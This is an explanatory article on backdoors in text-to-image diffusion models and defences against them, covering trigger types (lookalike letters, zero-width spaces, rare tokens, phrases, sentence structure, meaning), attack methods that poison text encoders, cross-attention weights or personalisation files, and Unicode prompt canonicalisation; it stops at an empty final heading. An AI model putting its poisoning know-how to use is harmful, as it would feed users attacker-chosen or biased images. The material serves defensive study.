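# Defences against backdoors in text-conditioned generative models: prompt canonicalisation, input perturbation and purification fine-tuning

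## How text-conditioned generators work and how they are backdoored

A text-conditioned generative model produces an image, a video or a sound from a written prompt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in such a model that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which may be a single odd character, a word, a phrase or even a meaning. The model then produces content chosen by the attacker, called the target, but otherwise works normally. Researchers have proposed three main families of defence. Prompt canonicalisation converts every prompt to one standard form before the model receives it. Perturbation and randomisation alter prompts, or the captions and images used in training, so that an exact trigger seldom reaches the model intact. Purification fine-tuning trains a suspect model a little further on a small clean dataset.

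Most of the evidence comes from text-to-image diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Each defence acts at one point in the process that turns a typed prompt into an image, so understanding the defences requires knowing how that process works.

### From prompt to image

A tokeniser first cuts a prompt such as "a dog on a bench" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes how Stable Diffusion's tokeniser puts the text in lower case, applies byte pair encoding (a scheme that keeps frequent letter strings whole and splits rare ones) and pads the result to a fixed length. Because the tokeniser works on character codes, replacing the Latin "o" in "dog" with a Cyrillic "o" changes the tokens, even though the two letters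 look the same on screen, since they have different Unicode codes.

The text encoder turns the tokens into vectors (embeddings). In early versions of Stable Diffusion, this encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder is a transformer, in which tokens influence one another's vectors, so one odd character can also shift the embeddings of neighbouring tokens. Below, $x$ is the prompt, $E$ is the encoder and $C = E(x)$ is its output, a matrix with one row per token.

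The picture itself comes from the denoiser. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this step affordable by running it on compressed images. An autoencoder shrinks each training image to a small array $z$, the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. Training then spoils the latent with a known amount of noise:

$$z_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

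Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, $k$ is the noise step, running from 1 to some maximum, and $\bar\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $k$ grows, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, a neural network with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt's embeddings, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the mean squared error of that prediction:

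$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,x,\,\epsilon,\,k}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, C)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over image-caption training pairs, noise samples and steps. Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder, so this loss trains only the denoiser.

The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Let $H$ be the matrix of image features inside such a layer, with one row per position in the picture. The layer computes

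$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = HW_Q,\quad K = CW_K,\quad V = CW_V$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weight matrices and $d$ is the number of columns of $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every image position (the queries, $Q$) against every token (the keys, $K$). The softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds up the tokens' values, $V$, with those weights. A position where the dog belongs thus takes most of its text information from the token "dog". Everything that the prompt contributes to the picture passes through $W_K$ and $W_V$, which is why some attackers change just these two matrices.

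To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. It usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between them by a factor called the guidance scale. This strengthens the prompt's effect on the image, including the effect of any trigger in the prompt. After the last step, the autoencoder decodes the denoised latent into the image.

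### What a backdoor is, formally

Let $G(x,\epsilon)$ be the image that a clean generator produces from prompt $x$ and starting noise $\epsilon$, and let $\tilde G$ be the backdoored generator. Write $x \oplus t$ for the prompt with trigger $t$ inserted, and $x^{*}$ for a prompt that describes what the attacker wants to appear instead. A working backdoor satisfies two conditions:

$$\tilde G(x,\epsilon) \approx G(x,\epsilon) \ \text{ for prompts without } t, \qquad \tilde G(x \oplus t,\epsilon) \approx G(x^{*},\epsilon)$$

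In the running example, $x$ is "a dog on a bench", $t$ is a Cyrillic "o", and $x^{*}$ might be "a bird on a bench". Here the target replaces an object, but it can also add a style, stamp a small patch on the corner of the picture, or be one fixed image, which then takes the place of $G(x^{*},\epsilon)$.

The attacker minimises a weighted sum of two terms. One penalises any difference from the clean model on ordinary prompts, and the other penalises any difference from the target on triggered prompts. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, writes several published attacks as special cases of this sum. A casual trial of the model finds nothing because the first term keeps its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the clean model's.

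### Where the backdoor sits

The first attacks on text-to-image models did not modify the denoiser. In a 2022 attack called Rickrolling, Struppek and colleagues altered only the CLIP text encoder, so that a prompt containing the trigger received nearly the same embedding as the target prompt. The denoiser then generated an image from that embedding.

In 2023 two groups moved the backdoor into the denoiser. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, which fine-tunes the denoiser to add patches, swap objects or change styles. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) used a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a network's frozen weights, to bind triggers to fixed images without changing the text encoder. EvilEdit followed in 2024 and, according to *REDEditing* (2025), changed only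 the cross-attention weights. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the edit took 17 seconds and needed no training images. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also edits cross-attention weights, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so that any phrasing of a chosen meaning acts as the trigger.

A backdoor can also arrive in a personalisation file, a small add-on that teaches a model one person's dog or one artist's style from a few pictures. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) paired such pictures with the wrong words, and their model drew a Chow Chow dog when the prompt said "beautiful car". They distinguished two types of attack, based on the personalisation methods Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the tokeniser's dictionary and learns an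 embedding for it while the denoiser stays frozen. DreamBooth keeps the existing tokens and retrains the denoiser. The DreamBooth attack was less reliable because the denoiser already associates those tokens with something else, so it sometimes produces the old content instead of the new.

A backdoor's location matters most for defences that work on the weights, because fine-tuning can only repair what it updates. People who fine-tune Stable Diffusion commonly leave the text encoder frozen, so a Rickrolling backdoor survives. The denoiser could not easily learn to resist it either, since it receives almost the same embedding for a triggered prompt as for an innocent request for the target. A much easier remedy is to replace the encoder with a copy from a trusted source, which works as long as the denoiser was trained with the clean encoder, as Struppek and colleagues assume. Replacing the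 encoder does not remove a BadT2I or EvilEdit backdoor, so the defender has to change the denoiser. If the backdoor is in a personalisation file or a separate adapter, the defender can simply not load that file or adapter, unless somebody has already merged it into the main weights.

Defences that work on the prompt act before the encoder, so in principle they can reach a backdoor anywhere in the model. The form of the trigger matters more for these defences than the backdoor's location, but location still matters somewhat. When the encoder is clean, the denoiser can react to a trigger only if the trigger changes the embedding noticeably. Chou and colleagues found that the rare string "mignneko" changed caption embeddings a good deal and worked on both of their datasets, celebrity faces and Pokémon pictures. The word "anonymous" worked on the faces but badly on the Pokémon captions, whose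 embeddings it hardly changed. Where the embeddings with and without the trigger were close, the target appeared about as often without the trigger as with it. An attacker who poisons the encoder does not face this limit, because the poisoned encoder can push the two embeddings apart.

### A downloaded model or poisoned training data

Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give two reasons why diffusion models are vulnerable to attack. Developers train them on data from many open sources, some of which may be poisoned, and finished models circulate on platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a manipulated copy. A defender's situation is quite different in each case.

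In the first case, a user downloads a model that already contains a backdoor, because the attacker either controlled all of its training or edited its weights directly. Chou and colleagues assume that the user tests the model's image quality on clean data before accepting it, and they design the attack to pass this test. Zhai and colleagues also consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and receives a backdoored one, which poses the same problem for defence. The attacker may later enter the trigger himself, for instance to get pornographic images past a prompt filter. The victim may also enter it unknowingly, by copying a prompt from an untrusted source or using a prompt-improvement tool that inserts a rare string (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Tuning Just Enough*).

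The user of a downloaded model can canonicalise and perturb prompts, since both happen at generation time and need no knowledge of the weights. They can also do purification fine-tuning if they have the weights, some computing time and a set of clean image–caption pairs. They can apply training-time randomisation only during purification, because the original training is already finished.

In the second situation, a developer trains or fine-tunes a model on data that an attacker has partly poisoned. The attacker controls only some of the images and captions. The developer can use all three families of defence. Training-time randomisation is especially suited to this situation because it can weaken the link between trigger and target while the model is still learning it. The developer can also canonicalise the training captions as well as later prompts, so that lookalike letters never reach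 the model. Purification after training is possible too, but it needs a dataset that the developer has reason to trust. A random sample of the suspect collection is unsuitable because, if 1% of the pairs are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten poisoned pairs.

Despite the many published attacks, it is still hard to say how dangerous poisoned data is by itself, because in most of them the attacker also controls the training procedure. BiBadDiff is an exception, as it only mislabels part of the training set. Lin and colleagues found that it placed its patch in 34.1% of triggered images, against 99.6% for the patch version of BadT2I, and took this as a sign that plain data poisoning is less effective with realistic prompts. However, their BiBadDiff model was poor in every respect and rendered only 19% of the details of ordinary prompts correctly, compared with 85% for the BadT2I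 model. It is therefore weak evidence about what poisoned data could do to a well-trained model.

### Measuring success and damage

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts whose output shows the target. If a tester inserts the trigger into 200 prompts and the target appears in 150 of the images, the ASR is 75%. If canonicalisation reduces the count to 10, the ASR falls to 5%. A clean model can also show the target by chance, for example when it is asked for a dog and draws something a judge takes for a cat, so testers need to know how often this happens to tell whether the remaining 5% comes from the backdoor.

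Image quality on trigger-free prompts is normally measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image to a list of numbers, its features, and the FID compares the features of generated images with those of real ones:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

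The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the mean features of the real and generated sets, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Suppose there is a single feature, with mean 5 and variance 4 in the real images and mean 7 and variance 9 in the generated ones. The means contribute $(5-7)^2 = 4$ and the variances $4 + 9 - 2\sqrt{36} = 1$, so the FID is 5. Two sets with identical means and covariances score 0. The FID also depends on the test set and the sampling, so it is mainly useful for comparisons within one study. Clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, scored 12.97 in the tests of Zhai and colleagues and 17.05 in those of Struppek and colleagues, both on 10,000 MS-COCO captions.

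FID is a weak indicator of whether a model is backdoored. The eight backdoored models of Zhai and colleagues scored between 12.75 and 13.44, and two scored better than the clean model. When evaluating a defence, FID is used to measure how much ordinary output quality is lost in lowering the ASR.

ASR is hard to measure because a person or a model has to decide whether each image shows the target. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of backdoor. EvilEdit used a ready-made image classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), and counted the images it assigned to the target's class. Struppek and colleagues thought a success rate did not suit their attack, so they reported the average CLIP similarity between the triggered images and the target prompt. For fixed target images, Chou and colleagues counted the outputs whose mean squared error from the target fell below a threshold.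 Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model, yes-or-no questions about each image and reported its answers alongside a ViT's for five attacks that turn dogs into cats on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also measured how much of the rest of the prompt still appeared in the triggered image.

| Attack | Part changed | ASR, ViT | ASR, GPT-4o | Rest of prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | text encoder | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% |
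| Personalisation, Textual Inversion type | new token embedding | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth type | denoiser | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | cross-attention weights | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I, object version | denoiser | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |

EvilEdit's score changes by 24 points depending on the judge, which is as large as the effect many defences could claim. Zhai and colleagues, using their own classifier and Stable Diffusion 1.4, reported 65.8% for the same dog-to-cat replacement that scores 24.8% and 40.3% here. So a defence that "reduces ASR to 30%" may have achieved a great deal or nothing, depending on who measured the starting point and how. The last column also matters, because Rickrolling's high ASR comes from a version designed to discard the user's whole prompt, which a user would notice at once, whereas EvilEdit changes the dog and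 leaves the scene alone.

Both measures can miss harm that occurs without the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, examined a Rickrolling encoder whose target was a black-and-white style. The model produced a colour picture when given the trigger-free prompt "a black and white photo of a cat". The average shift between the clean and poisoned encoders' embeddings was 9.4 times as large on 120 prompts that named a style as on 120 neutral prompts. For a backdoor whose target was a dog, the ratio was only 1.5. An average over thousands of assorted captions hides such damage because few of them mention the target. A prompt filter that stops every trigger would bring the ASR to zero but would not repair the encoder.

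### The generators in use in 2026

The attacks of 2022 to 2024 were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now dated. Both models use one text encoder and a U-Net (a convolutional network) as denoiser. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second encoder and made the U-Net three times as large. By March 2026, when *Tuning Just Enough* appeared, newer systems had replaced the U-Net with a transformer and used several large encoders, some taken from language models. FLUX has two encoders, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four.

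Backdoors remain practical in models with several text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* reports successful attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 using adapters that amount to less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters. The attacker often needs to poison only some of the three encoders, and which ones depends on whether the target is a whole scene, an object, a style or an action. Replacing the encoders takes the defender more work, because each one needs a trusted copy. Canonicalisation and perturbation are easier to adapt, because all the encoders receive the same prompt and one change reaches them all. Of these defences, purification most needs testing on such models, because a run that updates only the denoiser leaves unchanged up to four other components that could contain a backdoor.

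## Kinds of trigger, from odd symbols to ordinary words

A defence that changes the prompt before it reaches the encoder must break the trigger while keeping the user's request intact. How hard that is depends on how closely the trigger resembles normal writing. Chen and colleagues sort earlier attacks into word-level ones, whose trigger is a fixed character or word, and syntax-level ones, whose trigger is a sentence structure. Their own attack adds a semantic level. The word level is too broad for a defender because it includes both an invisible space and the phrase "beautiful car". A finer scale has five steps: symbols, rare tokens, ordinary words and phrases, sentence structure, and meaning that survives paraphrase.

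### Symbols and rare tokens

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin "o" (U+006F), the Cyrillic "o" (U+043E) and the Greek "o" (U+03BF). Struppek and colleagues used the Cyrillic "o" as a trigger. Replacing one letter was usually enough to change the whole picture, though a few prompts needed more replacements before every trace of the original content disappeared. In the prompt "A dog on a bench", either "o" could be replaced. The Cyrillic "o" in "dog" is the standard example of a symbol trigger used here.

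Other symbols can act as triggers without replacing a letter. Zhai and colleagues triggered most of their backdoors with the zero-width space (U+200B), which they chose because it has no meaning and people cannot see it, but the text encoder still receives it. Struppek and colleagues also used emoji, which people put in prompts for ordinary reasons too. When Chen and colleagues replaced some nouns in a sentence with emoji, the model still responded to it as the same sentence. A filter that strips every emoji would therefore sometimes remove part of the request.

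A single encoder can contain many backdoors, so finding one suspicious symbol does not rule out other triggers. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the triggers still reliably produced their targets.

Rare tokens, such as "cf" or Chou and colleagues' "mignneko", consist of plain letters, so a search for foreign or invisible characters misses them. In *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) decided against "cf" because detection tools and human readers notice it easily, and used homoglyphs and common words instead. Still, an unfamiliar string is only weak evidence of an attack, because personalisation files normally use a rare identifier, often written "[V]" in the literature, to stand for the user's own dog or backpack, and many personal names are just as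 rare.

### Ordinary words and the attacker's trade-off

The standard example of an ordinary-word trigger here is "beautiful car", which made the model of Huang and colleagues draw a Chow Chow. In their Textual Inversion type of attack, the whole phrase has its own single embedding. A prompt without the phrase never receives that embedding, so "beautiful" and "car" keep their normal meanings when they occur separately. "A beautiful red car" should therefore be harmless too, because the added word breaks up the phrase. In the DreamBooth type of attack, the phrase keeps its ordinary tokens, so the backdoor is not as cleanly confined to the exact phrase.

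Jiang and colleagues suggest "McDonald" and "teddy bear" as triggers that attract less attention than "cf". In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise existing attacks for relying on unnatural prompts that people find hard to read.

But a common phrase makes the attack easier to notice, because users will trigger it by accident. If one prompt in 10,000 contains "beautiful car", a service that handles a million prompts a day could return up to a hundred images of dogs that nobody requested, and somebody will complain. A rare string avoids such accidents but looks odd in a prompt.

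Which side of this trade-off matters more depends on who is meant to type the trigger. An attacker who types it himself gains nothing when other people type it by accident. Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a model and does not know what its users will type. If this attacker wants to show users political or sexual content, the attack depends on them typing the trigger for innocent reasons, and a common phrase reaches more of them.

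The second drawback of common words is that the backdoor can also affect prompts that do not contain the full trigger. Zhai and colleagues tested this with the phrase "I love diffusion", which their encoder splits into the common tokens "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". The backdoor was meant to stamp a small picture on the corner of the image. In their first attempt, prompts with only some of the words also produced the patch. A later version responded only when the complete phrase stood at the beginning of the prompt. Zhai and colleagues show sample images for both versions but give no rates, so it is unknown how often the later version still misfired. The test does show that this leakage can be avoided, so trying a few everyday words and seeing nothing strange gives a defender little evidence that a model has no backdoor.

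"I love diffusion" also shows that common words can form an uncommon phrase. Hardly anyone begins an image prompt that way, so the attacker avoids most accidental activations without using a strange-looking string. But the phrase has little to do with the picture, so a user who found it at the start of "I love diffusion a dog on a bench" could delete it without changing the picture they asked for. "Beautiful car" is much harder to deal with because it names the subject of the picture.

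### From strings to meanings

The triggers so far have been particular sequences of characters, but the model does not store its associations in that form. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with a dog-to-cat backdoor, which they built using captions that contained "dog", "dogs", "cat" or "cats". When they added the trigger to a prompt about a puppy, the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training. They describe the result as "kitty", young plus cat, and conclude that the backdoor works on meaning and is more than a mapping between words.

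The trigger in that experiment was still the zero-width space. The content to be replaced did generalise, though the evidence is an example image. One would expect this result because the denoiser receives embeddings, and those of "puppy" and "dog" are similar, so a change that turns dogs into cats also affects puppies. The backdoor can therefore alter more prompts than the words in the poisoned captions suggest. A word trigger can also carry over to its synonyms because their embeddings are close, which matters for defences that rewrite prompts.

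*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a particular syntactic structure as the trigger instead of a fixed string. In an invented example where the trigger is an opening "when" clause, "When the sun sets, a dog sits on a bench" would activate the backdoor, but "A dog sits on a bench at sunset" would not. No individual word is suspicious, and both prompts describe the same scene.

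Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 97.5%. When Chen and colleagues tested the attack for comparison with their own, it succeeded on 66.2% of triggered prompts. It also made images from clean captions much worse, with an FID of 48.70 against 24.49 for the unmodified model. They attribute this damage to the attack's location in the text encoder, where it can disturb the embeddings of clean prompts. However, they were evaluating a competitor, and the attack might do better with other settings. They also describe structural triggers as highly sensitive to changes in the prompt, which is a weakness because a user who rewords a sentence often changes its structure as well.

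The semantic attack of Chen and colleagues removes that weakness. Its trigger is a scene made up of a subject, an action, an object and a setting, such as "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly". Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 versions of the scene that they had not used to plant the backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 100 produced the target image, an astronaut on a horse on Mars. Their other trigger scenes were just as ordinary. One, a man holding an umbrella on the street, produced a pizza and a drink on a table with a success rate of 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.2% on SDXL.

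Paraphrases work because the encoder gives them similar embeddings and the cross-attention layers preserve the similarity. Let $C$ and $C'$ be the embedding matrices of two phrasings, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the distance between them. The values that the denoiser computes from the two prompts then satisfy

$$\lVert CW_V - C'W_V\rVert_F \le \varepsilon\,\lVert W_V\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same bound holds for the keys, with $W_K$ in place of $W_V$. If two phrasings have nearly the same embedding, the denoiser receives nearly the same information from both, and an edit to these weight matrices that redirects one will tend to redirect the other. The inequality does not say how small $\varepsilon$ is for real paraphrases. Chen and colleagues measured CLIP similarities of 0.65 to 0.94 between their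 test prompts and the trigger prompts, so the backdoor tolerated a good deal of variation.

A trigger defined by meaning has no sharp edge, and this brings back the problem of accidental activation. Chen and colleagues took the cat scene apart and measured how often incomplete or altered versions set off the backdoor:

| Change to the scene | Example prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
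| No subject | In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | That kitty moved across the yard | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No setting | A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | The cat is in the yard | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | A dog in the yard chased a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
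| Unrelated prompt | A prompt about people watching a kite at the beach | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On SDXL, more than a third of the prompts about a butterfly in a yard with no cat produced the target, so users of such a model would sometimes activate the backdoor without typing the full scene. This happened even though Chen and colleagues had trained the model to suppress such leakage. When they left out that part of the training, fragments of the trigger sentence activated the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL, compared with 3% and 6% when they included it. As with "I love diffusion", partial triggers are much more likely to expose a careless attack than a careful one.

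### When the subject of the picture is the trigger

In most attacks, the trigger is an addition to the prompt, or at least a special combination of words. Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues published in 2024, poisons training data so that the model gets a particular subject wrong, which makes the subject word itself the trigger. Chen and Zhu recreated the attack with 100 mislabelled pet photographs, using "dog" as the trigger and cats as the target. Every request for a dog is then a triggered prompt, so there are no dog prompts on which the model is supposed to behave well.

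Chen and Zhu compared the embeddings of prompts before and after the poisoning. Prompts containing the trigger word, "dog", moved the most. Prompts about the target, cats, moved less, but still more than unrelated prompts, which hardly changed. The poisoning thus also affected requests for the target that did not contain the trigger word. Their recreation used a small, deliberately poisoned training set, so it shows what such poisoning does to a model but gives little evidence of how much poisoned data a large web collection would need.

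A planted bias is harder for users to notice than an obvious error, such as a cat drawn in place of a dog. The attacker picks as the trigger a common sequence of words that people type for their own reasons, and the model responds with pictures that match the request but share a bias. For example, every doctor at work might have the same sex and skin colour. A test of how well text and image match does not detect this bias. An auditor has to know which bias to look for, and prompts without the trigger give normal results.

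Struppek and colleagues demonstrated a simple version in the text encoder by linking the word "male" to various added attributes, which then appeared only when a prompt contained the word. Jiang and colleagues list bias, advertising and harmful content as practical targets because they consider such images more likely to influence what users think. Accidental activation helps an attacker with these aims, because each innocent use of the word delivers the message to another person. The usual argument that a common trigger will soon expose the attack is weaker here, because a user who gets a plausible picture has little reason to report it.

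*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, describes its attack as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, meaning that each poisoned caption correctly describes its image. Developers who train on outside data can catch mislabelled examples, such as a cat captioned "dog", by looking for captions that do not match their images, but clean-label examples have no such mismatch. The poisoned images contain noise that people can barely see, and the trigger combines a substituted synonym with a rearranged sentence. The attack had a high success rate, left ordinary outputs largely unaffected and evaded mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

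Checking that captions are true therefore does not show that a dataset is safe. Searching them for strange characters or rare strings would not help against this attack either, because its trigger is normal English. A developer would have to detect the noise in the images, or weaken the association between the wording and the images during training.

### What a defender can remove

Restoring the Latin "o" in "dog" gives users the word they meant to type, and deleting a zero-width space changes nothing they can see. Removing "cf" or "mignneko" is also usually safe, unless the string is a name or identifies a personalisation file. These triggers contribute little or nothing to the intended picture.

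An ordinary-word trigger carries meaning that the user wants to keep. If a filter deletes the trigger from "a beautiful car parked by the sea", the prompt no longer asks for a car, and the user still doesn't get the picture they wanted. The defence has to preserve the request for a car while preventing the phrase from producing a dog. Rewording the prompt might work if the backdoor responds only to the exact phrase. Rewording is unreliable if the backdoor responds to the meaning, as in the butterfly scene, because any wording that preserves the request may also preserve the trigger.

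## Canonicalising the prompt

Prompt canonicalisation extends the repair of the Cyrillic "o" in "dog" to the whole prompt, so that many strings a reader would take for the same request become one string. Internet security had the same problem earlier, with fake web addresses that spell "paypal" with a Cyrillic "a", and a defender can reuse much of what already exists. A full procedure has six steps:

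1. Unicode normalisation, which gives a single encoding to characters that have several.
2. Removal of invisible characters.
3. Mapping of lookalikes, which replaces foreign letters with the Latin letters they resemble.
4. Case folding, which turns capitals into lower case.
5. Spelling correction, which replaces unknown words with likely dictionary words.
6. Deletion of words that a language model finds improbable.

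The steps up to case folding apply fixed rules to characters. Spelling correction and word deletion depend on guesses about what the user meant, so they can break more triggers but also spoil more prompts.

### Normalisation, invisible characters and lookalikes

The letter "õ" can be encoded as the single character U+00F5 or as a plain "o" followed by a combining tilde, U+0303, and the two look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four standard forms that remove such differences. NFD splits every accented letter into a base letter and its marks, which it puts in a fixed order. NFC does the same and then recombines them where a combined character exists. NFKD and NFKC also replace stylistic variants, so a superscript 5 becomes an ordinary 5 and a letter in a mathematical font becomes a plain letter.

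All four Unicode normalisation forms leave the Cyrillic "o" unchanged, because normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, and the Cyrillic and Latin letters are separate characters that look alike. Running NFKC therefore does not remove these homoglyphs from a prompt.

All four forms also leave the zero-width space in place, so removing it takes a separate rule. Unicode assigns the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point to characters that normally display nothing, and a filter can delete every character that has it.

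The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) handles lookalikes with a table that maps each character to a prototype, the letter or letters it resembles. To compare two strings, a program computes a skeleton of each. It converts the string to NFD, deletes the default-ignorable characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype and converts the result to NFD again. Text with Hebrew or Arabic letters needs reordering first. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, as "paypal" and its partly Cyrillic copy do.

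A skeleton would make a poor prompt, however. The table also maps the digit 1 to the letter "l", so the "11" in "bus number 11" would become "ll". The Unicode Consortium intends skeletons only for comparison and likens them to a hash code. For prompts, a defender needs a narrower table that turns non-Latin letters into Latin ones and leaves ordinary English characters alone.

The order of the steps affects the result. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, gives the example of the long s, "ſ", an old form of "s" that looks like an "f". The string "teſt" becomes "test" if NFKC runs first, but "teft" if the lookalike table does. Case folding has to come after the lookalike mapping, because the Cyrillic capital "В" looks like a Latin "B", but its lower-case form, "в", does not look like a "b".

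Unicode's confusables table is also incomplete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo reports that 377 of the 793 missing characters resemble "l", "i" or "j". An attacker could use one of the missing characters as a trigger, so a cautious defender would also flag any character that the service's users do not normally type.

### What CLIP's tokeniser already does

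OpenAI's CLIP tokeniser already does some of this cleaning. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer* contains a copy, which runs every prompt through ftfy, a library that repairs garbled text, then decodes HTML character references, reduces each run of spaces to one and converts the text to lower case. By default, ftfy applies NFC, splits Latin ligatures and replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones. It can apply NFKC instead, but according to its documentation this sometimes changes the meaning, for instance by turning "10³" into "103".

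None of this removes the usual symbol triggers. ftfy's *“Fixer” functions* lists the control characters that the library deletes, but the list does not include the zero-width space. The tokeniser does not treat this character as a space, so it reaches the encoder separately from the words around it. The tokeniser treats a Cyrillic "o" as a letter and leaves it inside "dog", so the word still gets the wrong tokens.

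Other versions of the tokeniser may clean text differently, so a defender has to test the one in use rather than rely on the name of a setting. For example, OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP, has a cleaning option called "canonicalize" that removes punctuation and converts text to lower case but leaves a Cyrillic "o" unchanged.

A filter placed before the tokeniser misses foreign letters written as HTML character references. These references contain only ASCII characters, so the filter leaves them unchanged, and the tokeniser's HTML step then decodes them into foreign letters. To prevent this, the filter should decode the references before it does anything else. OpenAI's code decodes them twice in a row, so the filter should repeat its steps until the text stops changing.

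### Five characters, step by step

The table follows five possible trigger characters through the steps. Each column shows what that step does to the original character.

| Character | NFC, NFKC | NFD, NFKD | Removal of invisible characters | Lookalike mapping | Case folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "o", U+043E | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | U+006F, Latin "o" | unchanged |
| Armenian "oh", U+0585 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | U+006F, Latin "o" | unchanged |
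| "õ", U+00F5 | unchanged | U+006F + U+0303 | unchanged | keeps its tilde | unchanged |
| Zero-width space, U+200B | unchanged | unchanged | deleted | unchanged | unchanged |
| Dog-face emoji, U+1F436 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

With the Cyrillic trigger, the word "dog" is the sequence U+0064, U+043E, U+0067. All four normalisation forms leave this sequence unchanged. The lookalike mapping replaces the middle character with U+006F, the Latin "o", which gives the ordinary English word. The Armenian letter works the same way, since a lookalike table on a mailing list of IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, describes it as identical to the Latin "o".

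The skeleton procedure separates "õ" into "o" and a combining tilde but keeps both, because readers can see the difference between "õ" and "o". To remove an "õ" trigger, the defender has to convert the prompt to NFD and delete the combining marks, which also removes every other accent.

The emoji passes through every step. Struppek and colleagues foresaw this, and thought that an automatic scan for non-Latin characters could detect homoglyphs but would probably miss triggers such as emoji and acronyms. Emoji are hard to catch with a check for mixed scripts because Unicode treats them as common to all scripts, and an acronym such as "NASA" consists of Latin letters. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replied that software can easily detect and replace lookalike letters even if people cannot spot them. They used a dictionary that maps such letters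 to the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters, but combined it with random changes to the prompt, so their results do not measure the effect of the mapping alone. Both groups are right about the triggers they had in mind, since mapping can handle a Cyrillic "o" but an emoji has no Latin letter to map to.

A defender could replace each emoji with its name, so that the dog-face emoji becomes the words "dog face". This would remove the trigger character and keep most of what the user asked for. The defence would need testing, because a backdoor that responds to the emoji's meaning might respond to its name too.

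### When canonicalisation succeeds

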